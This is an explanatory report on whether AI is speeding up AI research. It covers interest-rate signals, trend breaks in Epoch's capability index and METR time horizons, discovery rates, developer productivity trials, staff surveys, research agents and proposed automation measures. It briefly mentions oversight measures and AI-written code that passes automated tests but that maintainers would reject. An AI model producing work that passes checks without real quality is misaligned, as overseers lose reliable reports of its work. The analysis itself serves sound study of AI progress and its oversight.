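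The result is striking, but it rests on only 15 release dates, and the significance test assumes that those dates are as good as random. Inflation and central-bank decisions also moved bond prices substantially in those two years. If the result is right, it weakens the case for using interest rates as an alarm, because yields fell while AI was improving quickly.

By July 2026 the Stanford lab described real rates as elevated but not decisively outside their historical range, which it counts as mild evidence. The lab uses the ten-year rate, whereas Chow and his colleagues used rates for 30 to 50 years. A ten-year rate is more sensitive to a transformation before 2036 but does not reflect any later one. Heavy government borrowing or competition among companies for money to build data centres would also raise it, whatever investors believed about explosive growth. Even a clear rise would reflect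 investors' expectations, as share prices do, and investors may know little about what happens inside the laboratories.

### Why national figures would react late

A loop confined to a few companies could become strong before it affected national output. Suppose AI developers produce 0.2 per cent of output and triple in size every year, while everything else grows by 2 per cent. National growth is 2.4 per cent in the first year, 3.2 in the second, 5.4 in the third and 11.6 in the fourth. Because the figures are noisy, an analyst could easily miss the change in the first two years. It would also be a mistake to read the later rise as self-sustaining acceleration, because the developers' growth rate never changed, as in the earlier example of two firms' combined revenue.

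Accounting adds to the delay because statisticians value the research a company does for its own use mainly at cost. If AI agents made a company's research ten times as productive on the same budget, the national accounts would record about the same amount of research as before. The gain would appear only when the company sold better products and its customers learned to use them.

Nordhaus expected his indicators to "flash warning signals" long before workers lost nearly all their share of income. They may well do so if the whole economy transforms slowly, but a negative result is very weak evidence against a feedback loop inside AI research.

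### Indicators nearer the laboratories

AI companies' revenue reacts sooner than national output. In Todd's figures, the leading companies' combined revenue was accelerating in early 2026, while national productivity growth was close to its long-run average. But revenue depends on prices and customers as well as technology, and part of that acceleration came from Anthropic's growing share of the total. Revenue is most useful for checking whether better models bring in the money for more chips.

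Research spending is closer to the feedback loop, but it is an input, so if spending and progress speed up together, the extra money may explain the extra progress. Accelerating progress would be much better evidence of feedback if spending, adjusted for the falling price of chips, grew steadily.

Knowing how a single company divides that spending would allow a version of Nordhaus's substitution test within it. Suppose a laboratory spends 60 per cent of its research budget on computing and 40 per cent on staff, and computing then becomes half as expensive relative to wages. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ imply opposite results. If σ is 2.58, computing's share rises to about 82 per cent. If σ is roughly zero, the share falls to about 43 per cent, because the laboratory needs the same amount of computing per researcher and now pays less for it.

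The share of a laboratory's research budget spent on computing would be much less informative than how that share responds to prices. Computing may already take most of the budget simply because experiments are expensive. Long chip contracts and bidding wars over star researchers would obscure the response for a year or more.

A laboratory could get a more specific signal by measuring the computing power that runs AI researchers separately from the computing power used for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate that self-sustaining acceleration would require spending at least half of the research budget on running AI researchers. A company can measure this share every month, whereas the bureau took until December to revise its productivity figure for the summer.

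## Trend breaks in measures of AI capability

If AI speeds up AI research, models should improve faster. Two public series go back far enough to check this, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon. Both began rising faster in 2024, when AI was still doing very little research.

### How the two measures work

Old models score close to zero on recent benchmarks, and recent models get almost everything right on old ones, so no single benchmark covers the whole period. Epoch AI combines nearly 40 of them. It assumes that scores on every benchmark follow an S-shaped curve,

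score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. Epoch then searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores at once. With D at 140 and α at 0.1, for example, a model with a capability of 140 scores 50 per cent and one with a capability of 150 scores 73 per cent. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch fixes them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

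The time horizon needs human results as well. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, describes the calculation. METR records how long skilled people take over each task, estimates how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which that chance is 50 per cent. The curve has the same shape as Epoch's, with logarithms of time in place of capability and difficulty:

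chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 0.6, the model completes 80 per cent of tasks that take about 12 minutes, 50 per cent of two-hour tasks and 30 per cent of eight-hour tasks.

### Straight on one scale, curved on another

The table below uses the benchmark from the first example and follows an invented series of models whose time horizon quadruples every year.

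| Year | Benchmark score | Capability index | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 140 | 1 hour |
| 1 | 73% | 150 | 4 hours |
| 2 | 88% | 160 | 16 hours |
| 3 | 95% | 170 | 64 hours |

The same progress slows down on the benchmark, stays steady on the index and accelerates when measured in hours. Real models show the same contrast. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives time horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. That step added more hours than all the progress before it, but it was about 1.3 doublings, compared with about 13 between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5.

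No experiment can show which scale of AI capability is the true one. Equal steps on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) represent equal gains only because Epoch assumes the same S-shaped curve for every benchmark. To look for feedback, an analyst needs a scale on which capability rises in a straight line when algorithmic efficiency grows at a constant rate, as in the growth models. The ECI roughly meets this requirement, since multiplying training compute by a fixed factor adds about the same number of points. So does the logarithm of the time horizon, which rises roughly in line with the ECI.

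### The breaks in the public data

Epoch AI looked for a break in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) using 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. It kept the 17 that set a new record on release and fitted two connected straight lines to their scores. In the best fit, the lines met on 8 April 2024. Growth was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, an 85 per cent increase.

The size and date of the speed-up are highly uncertain. When Epoch resampled the models, 90 per cent of its estimates fell between 1.3-fold and 3.1-fold for the speed-up and between March 2023 and August 2024 for the break. The bent line scored better than a single straight line in 80 to 90 per cent of the resampled datasets, depending on the penalty for extra parameters. Epoch tried 5,000 possible dates but counted the date as one ordinary parameter, so the comparison probably favours the bent line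 somewhat. The comparison also left out smooth curves.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date, and judged each by how well it predicted later models' scores from those of earlier models. On the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, the best forecasts came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem in text before answering) and one for all others. But several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the growth rate remained uncertain.

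METR's estimates changed over a similar period.

| Estimate | Slower trend | Faster trend |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, ECI to December 2025 | 8.3 points a year | 15.5 points a year from April 2024 |
| Epoch AI, ECI to September 2026 | 6 points a year, non-reasoning models | 14 points a year, reasoning models |
| METR's first study, early 2025 | Doubling every 7 months | Possibly every 3 to 5 months from 2024 |
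| METR's update, early 2026 | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months in 2024–25, or every 3 in 2025 alone |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | – | Doubling every 3.6 months |

The first study's hint of a faster trend was based on only six data points, according to *METR Time Horizons*. The latest doubling time from Kinniment and colleagues is 3.6 months, which means 3.3 doublings a year instead of 1.7, so growth in the time horizon sped up by about as much as growth in the ECI. Epoch's fit to METR's earlier data gave a smaller change, with a trend 40 per cent faster from October 2024.

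METR's trend is more reliable than its estimates for single models. Cotra reports a 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.6 of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model had solved nearly all of METR's tasks and few of the remaining ones were long. At the recent pace, it covers about 13 months of progress. The pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. Plausible errors in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but they changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not affect the doubling time. One bias that could affect it remains untested. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the long tasks would look too short, and the horizon would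 be growing faster than METR estimates.

Cotra's forecasts show how much one noisy measurement can change an expert's view. In January she expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but after the Opus 4.6 measurement she thought that was much too conservative. In November the best public models reached up to 27 hours. METR had introduced new, harder tasks by then, so the comparison is rough, but her first forecast looks accurate.

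The ECI has grown at a nearly constant rate since the break. In Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, the record score rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and by 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. This suggests that the growth rate rose once, in 2024, whereas self-sustaining acceleration would make it keep rising.

A moderate rise could still go undetected in the data. Suppose the total elasticity had been 1.2, as in the earlier example, with efficiency at first tripling every year and computing power growing 3.3-fold. Multiplying the logarithms of both by 6.5 points gives growth of about 16 points in the first year and 18 in the second. Both figures fall within Epoch's 90 per cent interval for Fable 5, which implies growth of 11 to 19 points a year since GPT-5.

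### Why the 2024 break was not feedback

In April 2024 the best models had time horizons of less than nine minutes, according to the figures published with Epoch's analysis, and researchers had developed that year's models with help from even weaker ones. Such assistants seem unlikely to have almost doubled the pace of the whole field. According to the forum commenter Popst, the first coding help that really sped up researchers at the laboratories came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-Codex, at least 18 months after the break. Others would choose the coding agents of early 2025, but even those came most of a year after the break.

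A feedback alarm triggered by any significant rise in the growth rate would therefore have given a false positive. It would also have been slow, since Epoch dated the break using data that ran to 20 months after it.

Reasoning models are a better explanation, although OpenAI released the first of them in September 2024, after the end of Epoch's 90 per cent interval for the date of the break. Epoch required its two trend lines to meet, and a sudden jump in scores makes this kind of fit place the break some months too early. The scores contain such a jump, from 130 for the best earlier model to 136.6 for the reasoning model o1-mini.

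Progress in non-reasoning models seems to have sped up as well. Their top score rose by about 3 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, then by about 11 a year until GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The lower figure depends heavily on GPT-4's score. Epoch's interval for that score runs from 121 to 130, so early growth could be anywhere from zero to 7 points a year. Either GPT-4's score was high by chance or something besides reasoning also changed in 2024.

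### Other ways to bend the curve

Reinforcement learning can produce a burst of progress while laboratories expand it from a small base. If it starts at 1 per cent of training computing power and grows tenfold a year while the total grows 3.5-fold, its share reaches 23 per cent after three years and 67 per cent after four. After that, it can hardly grow faster than the total, so the burst ends. *METR Time Horizons* expected this slowdown in 2026 or 2027.

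A burst of progress from reinforcement learning might still be evidence about how strong the feedback could become. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that if AI labour did not cause the faster progress, research effort must be yielding more than he had thought. Higher returns to research raise the total elasticity, so the loop would be stronger once AI does the research. This holds only if researchers can expect to find more methods as productive as reinforcement learning.

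Reasoning models also use more computing power for each answer. Epoch notes that this increase, heavier reinforcement learning and written reasoning all arrived within a few months, so the capability series alone can't show how much each contributed. Comparing models at the same cost per task would show how much of the gain came from longer thinking.

A larger training run also brings progress forward. On the earlier slope, five times as much computing power adds about 10 ECI points, or around eight months of progress at the recent pace. A company that makes one such jump can appear to accelerate, then fall back to trend when it can't afford another.

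Benchmark selection is a harder problem because it could affect both measures. The three series that accelerated in Epoch's report concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. A fourth series, based on the WeirdML benchmark, did not accelerate, though it covers only about a year before reasoning models and so could have missed a break. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that laboratories have not emphasised in training. If benchmark designers added more tasks of the kinds new models were good at, the ECI would also accelerate without any change in general ability. The agreement between the ECI and the time horizon is therefore weaker evidence that general ability accelerated than it appears.

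Automatic checks can also overstate useful ability. METR's *Notes* reports that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed one benchmark's tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, for the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to research next depends on this kind of judgement, so a feedback loop could stall at that step while the time horizon kept doubling.

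### Discoveries in security, mathematics and algorithms

Benchmarks measure what models can do under test conditions. In METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked at actual discoveries, made by people or AI, and checked whether the pace changed around January 2026.

The clearest change was in security. The table shows the number of newly disclosed vulnerabilities (flaws that attackers could exploit) in four organisations' software.

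| Software | 2025 | 2026 so far | Yearly pace relative to 2025 | Share marked as AI finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8.3 times | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 10.9 times | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 1.3% |

People who find flaws don't always disclose their use of AI, so the figures in the last column may be too low. The number of important flaws found has probably risen less than the total. In the first half of 2026, one database recorded 45 per cent more vulnerabilities than in the previous six months but only 10 per cent more that attackers had exploited, though attackers can take months or years to exploit a vulnerability.

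Cunningham and Rush found that progress in mathematics has probably accelerated, but that the acceleration is hard to measure. Monthly combinatorics submissions to the main preprint server roughly doubled between January and July 2026, but more papers need not mean more discoveries. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found no increase in results per paper. Lists of open problems drawn up before AI could solve them provide better evidence. By August, AI had helped resolve three of these problems, including the Jacobian conjecture, to which Claude Fable helped find a counterexample. Cunningham and Rush still consider this weak evidence of acceleration.

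The public record showed no clear acceleration in algorithms, the area closest to the feedback loop. Cunningham and Rush followed seven long-running series. The chess engine Stockfish kept gaining about 50 rating points a year, and only one of its changes, a speed-up of 0.6 per cent, was credited to a language model. Annual releases of Gurobi, a commercial program for optimisation problems, brought speed-ups of 13, 9, 13 and 1 per cent between 2022 and 2025. AI had set a record for training a small image-recognition model, cutting the time by 23 per cent, but people had made improvements of that size before.

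Cunningham and Rush call this something of a puzzle, since other researchers had reported AI advances on every optimisation problem they tried. One possible reason is that work on security vulnerabilities gets far more funding. Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million of free AI use for finding and fixing them, and nobody spends that much on making Stockfish faster. Another possible reason is that laboratories keep improvements in AI training secret, as they have good reason to do. The public series are therefore fairly good evidence that cheap, widely available AI had not transformed algorithm research by August 2026, but poor evidence about research inside the laboratories.

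### Two readings of 2026

In spring 2026 some observers thought a second break had begun. Todd examined the case for it after the release of Claude Mythos Preview, which seemed to represent six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Outsiders who converted its score to Epoch's scale got about 161, roughly on trend. A commenter pointed out that both results used Anthropic's data, and that the conversion simply allowed comparison with other companies' models. Anthropic had been behind on the ECI, so the model could be well above Anthropic's own trend while still being on trend for the field.

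Todd considered four explanations:

- a fluke, since one model says little about a trend
- an unusually large training run, which the price suggested, as Mythos cost about five times as much to use
- general skills that make long tasks hardly harder than medium ones, so that time horizons grow faster than exponentially
- researchers so much more productive with AI that progress had tripled

He thought the first two were the most plausible. His estimate of how much AI helps researchers implied that overall progress was only about 1.2 times faster, far too little to explain a threefold jump. He also looked at the price of computing, which had been falling by about 30 per cent a year but then rose by about 30 per cent in four months. That rise is consistent with AI workers becoming more valuable, but popular coding products could explain it equally well.

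Todd proposed checking whether the next one or two major releases were above the ECI trend. The second break had not appeared in Epoch's September data. GPT-5.5 Pro was 1.6 points above the fitted line and Claude Fable 5 was 0.5 above, both well within the normal scatter. By the start of September, no model had beaten Fable 5, and the line had risen to almost 3 points above its score.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He judges the loop's strength from OpenAI data and compares measured progress with the fast takeoff in the "AI 2027" scenario. He sees no runaway acceleration and argues that just maintaining the current pace takes exponentially more resources. He still expects extremely rapid progress and says he could be wrong.

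Naam's multiple is plausible but depends on how much AI helps researchers, and the two estimates by Cunningham and colleagues described earlier differ on this. Their main estimate puts the loop less than a factor of two short of the threshold, while their alternative method puts it 5 to 10 times short, the same as Naam's multiple.

We can't tell from the straight ECI line which of these estimates is right. Naam suggests that better AI may be needed just to maintain the pace of progress. If so, AI's contribution could be growing while other sources of progress fade, and the line would stay straight. A weak feedback loop combined with steadily growing inputs would produce the same line.

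### What would favour feedback

Suppose growth in the ECI rose from 15 to 18 points a year. If training compute still grew 3.3-fold a year, the earlier slope would imply that algorithmic efficiency was improving 4.8-fold a year instead of threefold. But the index would rise just as fast if efficiency still tripled each year and training compute grew 5.3-fold. An analyst needs data on training compute to distinguish these cases. If algorithmic progress did speed up, the analyst then has to rule out causes other than self-reinforcing feedback.

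| Cause | Expected pattern | Data needed to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from a small base | A burst on tasks with checkable answers, then a slowdown | Its share of training computing power |
| Longer reasoning | A jump that shrinks when models have equal budgets | Cost per task |
| Larger training runs | Gains in line with computing power | Computing power used for each model |
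| Changing benchmarks | A bend that disappears on a fixed set of tests | Old and new models' scores on the same tests |
| Feedback | A growth rate that keeps rising after AI takes over more research | Staff, experiments and AI's share of the research, over time |

The timing of a trend break would be especially informative. If AI's contribution to research jumped at one laboratory, that laboratory's models should start improving faster about one development cycle later, and should do so before the models of a rival that was slower to adopt similar tools. This difference would be harder to see if the laboratories shared ideas and staff. Laboratories would also have to date each model from its first internal use by researchers, since public release can come much later.

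A change in the trend would have to be large or last a long time to be detectable. On Epoch's September trend, a record-setting model in early December 2026 would have to score about 175, which is 6 points above the trend line, to fall outside the 90 per cent interval. Growth of 18 points a year since September would have put it less than one point above the line.

A laboratory could get a cleaner series by measuring the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed level, say 150 points, with the same budget for each answer. If that amount fell threefold one year, fivefold the next and eightfold the year after, while staff and experiments grew at a steady rate, feedback would be a strong explanation, particularly if records showed AI making a growing share of the improvements. The laboratory would have to keep the test questions private, because models that had seen the answers in training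 would seem to need less computing power than they really did.

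## Experiments and surveys on how much AI speeds up researchers

A feedback loop in AI research requires that better models make researchers more productive. Capability trends can't show whether they do, so METR and others have tried to measure uplift, the factor by which AI assistance multiplies a person's output, and in the best-known experiment AI made people slower.

### The trial of early 2025

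*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial at METR with 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

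Earlier studies counted lines of code or completed changes, but AI can raise both without making anyone more productive, for example by writing longer code. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by defining each task before randomly assigning whether AI was allowed, then measuring how long the task took.

Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. Outside experts were further off, with economists forecasting a reduction of 39 per cent and machine-learning specialists 38 per cent.

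The slowdown result is now out of date. The models were far weaker than today's, fewer than half of the programmers had used Cursor before, and they knew their code so well that AI could add little. The gap between the programmers' perceived and measured speed still matters, because much of the later evidence comes from asking people how much AI helps them. Nobody knows whether the gap is as large for people who work with today's agents.

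### Why the follow-up trial broke down

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. It published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026).

| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 developers from the first | −18% | −38% to +9% |
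| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither of the newer results rules out zero speedup, but METR thinks the true gain was larger. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Among those who did join, 30 to 50 per cent held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting anything that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

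Omitting tasks of this kind can hide most of the effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts two of them to one hour each and the other eight to nine and a half hours each, which saves 22 per cent of the total time. If the developer submits only those eight to the trial, the measured saving will be only 5 per cent.

Measuring time had also become harder because many developers worked on something else while an agent ran. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless concludes that recent models speed developers up materially. This conclusion is plausible, but it is based more on what participants told METR and on the missing tasks than on the measured times.

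METR is considering shorter and more intensive experiments, fixed tasks, or assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. The last design would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even fewer might volunteer. The more AI helps, the more it costs to pay developers to work without it, so trials like these will become harder to run as the feedback loop gets stronger.

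### Faster work and more valuable work

Surveys cost less than experiments and don't require anyone to work without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked respondents in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

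AI can increase researchers' speed more than the value of their work, because they take on extra tasks that AI makes quick. Suppose a researcher used to spend 40 hours a week on analysis, and AI makes analysis 1.25 times as fast and chart-building ten times as fast. She now spends 32 hours on analysis, which would once have taken 40, and eight hours on charts, which would have taken 80. She does 120 hours' worth of work in 40 hours, so she is three times as fast. But if an hour of chart-building without AI was worth a tenth as much as an hour of analysis, the value of her work has risen by 20 per cent.

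Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. On these figures, uplift is still growing, though more slowly than before. But respondents gave the March 2025 figure from memory, and METR's first trial found that AI slowed down a different group of people at about that time.

The reported gains are probably too high. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the gap in the first trial. METR also examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the finished work of two of them, and judged that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond.

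### What Anthropic's staff report

In June 2026, Anthropic reported the results of a March poll of 130 employees on its research teams. Their median estimate of the uplift from Claude Mythos Preview was fourfold, the figure used earlier to estimate the loop's strength. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which partly avoided counting extra work done only because AI made it easy. Anthropic still expects the true figure was somewhat lower, citing METR's finding that developers overestimate their gains.

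Usage data were consistent with this. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

It isn't obvious what a fourfold gain means for a whole company. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a strict reading, in which Anthropic would be equally happy to lose its AI tools if each technical employee could do four hours' work in every hour. The title goes on to say that such a gain would "radically shorten" the writer's timelines for advanced AI. A median of individual estimates is much weaker evidence than that. (Anthropic's staff have since reported a roughly twelvefold uplift, which METR examined in its assessment of the company.)

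Anthropic also tested whether its models can choose the next step in a research project. It collected 129 moments from real sessions at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and showed the models only the work up to that point. Another Claude model, with access to the session's outcome, then compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51 per cent of the time and Mythos Preview's 64 per cent of the time. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20 per cent of the time. The improvement from 51 to 64 per cent is more informative than either figure alone, since both models were tested on the same 129 moments.

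### A survey meant to rule out automation

Staff surveys can also err in the other direction. For its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. It reported that none of them thought it could. Mainly on this basis, Anthropic concluded that the model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

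In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticised the survey as weak evidence. The lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so the results would have looked the same whether all 16 thought the chance was 40 per cent or 1 per cent. The wording may also have influenced their answers, since it presented the survey as a main input to the decision and asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

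Five of the 16 initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR found no sign of strong pressure but saw only summaries of these conversations. One of the five never answered the question directly, and METR objected to Anthropic counting this as a no. After its own trials, METR also doubted that people can accurately judge AI's effect on their work, particularly when they have to imagine better tools.

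METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a scientific field. It also pointed out a gap in the argument, because progress might accelerate enormously without full automation if AI did all the coding, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction of research.

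METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an answer option for chances below 1 per cent. These changes would help, but a survey about replacing researchers would probably still miss an early feedback loop. A poll about productivity is more likely to raise a false alarm.

### Agents that attempt whole research projects

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), a group led from Princeton, gave agents entire research questions. These were the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables starts receiving a different kind of data. The agents could not look up the answers, and researchers who had written the papers graded the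 results as they would grade a conference submission.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra computing power for experiments. The reviewers gave one paper 2 out of 6 (reject) and the other 1 out of 6 (strong reject).

The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only for logistics and a bug in the agent software. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

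The agents' research judgement was much worse. They began with ideas similar to the original authors', but dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, then argued that no such detector could exist. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Each agent left more than half of its model budget unspent.

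Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software. That agent made better use of real data but had many of the same problems, and it used up its $3,000 in just over two days.

Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents would fail. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way, working over months while the agents had days. Some of the study's core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and they disclose this as a possible bias. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5, because the company had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. The grades were low enough that slightly harsh reviewing probably didn't change the verdict, but newer models could well do better.

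Agents have done far better when a project has a clear score. Anthropic describes an experiment in which Claude agents looked for ways to let a weak model supervise the training of a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and the score, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

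Anthropic argues that most AI progress comes from incremental work of this kind, not from rare big ideas. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how much the leading laboratories depend on open-ended research. If Anthropic is right, the feedback loop could become much stronger before agents can write a good conference paper.

### From faster coding to faster progress

Even an accurate measurement of how much AI speeds up a task would overstate AI's effect on AI progress. Suppose coding is half of a researcher's job and AI makes it five times faster. Work that took ten hours now takes six, with one hour for coding and five for everything else, so the whole job is about 1.7 times faster (10/6). If the researcher also needs an extra hour to check the AI's code, the speedup falls to about 1.4 (10/7).

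Speeding up individuals also doesn't necessarily speed up their organisation. O'Reilly reports that the software company CircleCI analysed 28 million runs of the automated processes that test and build code. Teams completed 59 per cent more runs than before, but the median team completed 7 per cent fewer on its main branch, the version of the code from which products are built. The 59 per cent increase may mostly reflect the busiest teams, so the contrast could be smaller than it looks.

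Research effort includes computing power for experiments as well as labour. If labour accounts for a third of effort, as in the earlier estimate of the loop's strength, a labour uplift of 1.67 multiplies effort by 1.67^(1/3) ≈ 1.19. Progress speeds up by less than this because more effort also means more duplicated work. With the example exponent of 0.6 from the growth models, progress becomes 1.19^0.6 ≈ 1.11 times as fast.

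| Stage | Gain | Why it is smaller than the one before |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 5 times | |
| The researcher's whole job | 1.67 times | AI doesn't speed up the other half |
| Research effort | 1.19 times | Computing power for experiments stays the same |
| Pace of progress | 1.11 times | Some of the extra work is duplicated |

On the same assumptions, the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported would make progress about 1.3 times as fast. The speedup would be even smaller if a shortage of experiments strictly limited progress.

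This calculation could also understate the gain, because it assumes that the researcher keeps doing the same mix of work. With faster coding, she might choose projects that need more code and less of everything else. If the two kinds of work can replace each other as easily as in the Cobb–Douglas function described earlier, coding five times faster multiplies her output by √5 ≈ 2.2, which is more than the doubling she would get from instant coding with the old mix. A survey about the value of work can capture this benefit, which a trial with fixed tasks would miss.

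### Which measurements could reveal feedback

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures that companies, governments and outside researchers could track. Six are mainly about oversight. They include how often AI-written work contains defects, how much AI contributes to major decisions, and what AI systems may do without human approval. Another is the score on tests of AI research skills. The other seven are more relevant to self-reinforcing feedback.

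| Measure | Possible sign of automation | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | More time directing and checking AI | New company priorities |
| Staff surveys | Larger reported gains | People overestimate the benefit |
| Number of researchers | Fewer people for the same work | Funding or the job market |
| Use of computing power | More for internal AI agents, relative to customers | Changes in customer demand |
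| Computing's share of research spending | A rising share | Larger training runs or dearer chips |
| People, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks | AI does best without people | The choice of tasks |
| Computing power needed to reach a given score | A faster fall | Better data or larger training runs |

The first five mostly measure adoption. A company could move researchers from writing code to supervising agents, and spend heavily on those agents, without making faster progress. Computing's share of spending is especially ambiguous because higher chip prices can raise it without any automation. The number of researchers could even rise at first, because people become more valuable while AI can do only part of the work.

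Time records would show how much of the job AI has actually sped up, which had to be assumed in the calculation above. They can't show whether the time saved led to better research.

Wider use of AI can look like feedback even in a good measure of productivity. Suppose AI multiplies each user's output by 1.67 and never improves. If the share of researchers using it grows from 20 to 80 per cent, average output rises from 1.13 to 1.53 times the level without AI. Progress speeds up, but only until everyone uses the tools. In a feedback loop, the multiplier would also keep rising for existing users each time they switched to a better model.

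The comparison of teams comes closest to testing this. If a laboratory repeated it with each new model, using similar people and tasks, it could measure how much an improvement in AI raises researchers' output. If the laboratory also reported its growth in staff and chips, the computing power needed to reach a given score would show whether the extra output leads to better algorithms. These two measures cover both halves of the loop, but they are among the more expensive to collect. The team comparison could also be undermined by reluctance to work without AI, which spoiled METR's second trial.

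Chan and colleagues warn that many of their measures lag behind events, and that companies could understate automation to avoid government intervention. They also expect the last bottleneck to matter a lot. If AI instantly does 95 per cent of the work and people do the remaining 5 per cent at their old speed, research goes 20 times as fast, as long as nothing else limits it. If AI then takes over half of what remains, research goes 40 times as fast, but AI's share of the work rises only to 97.5 per cent.

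## METR's assessment of acceleration inside Anthropic

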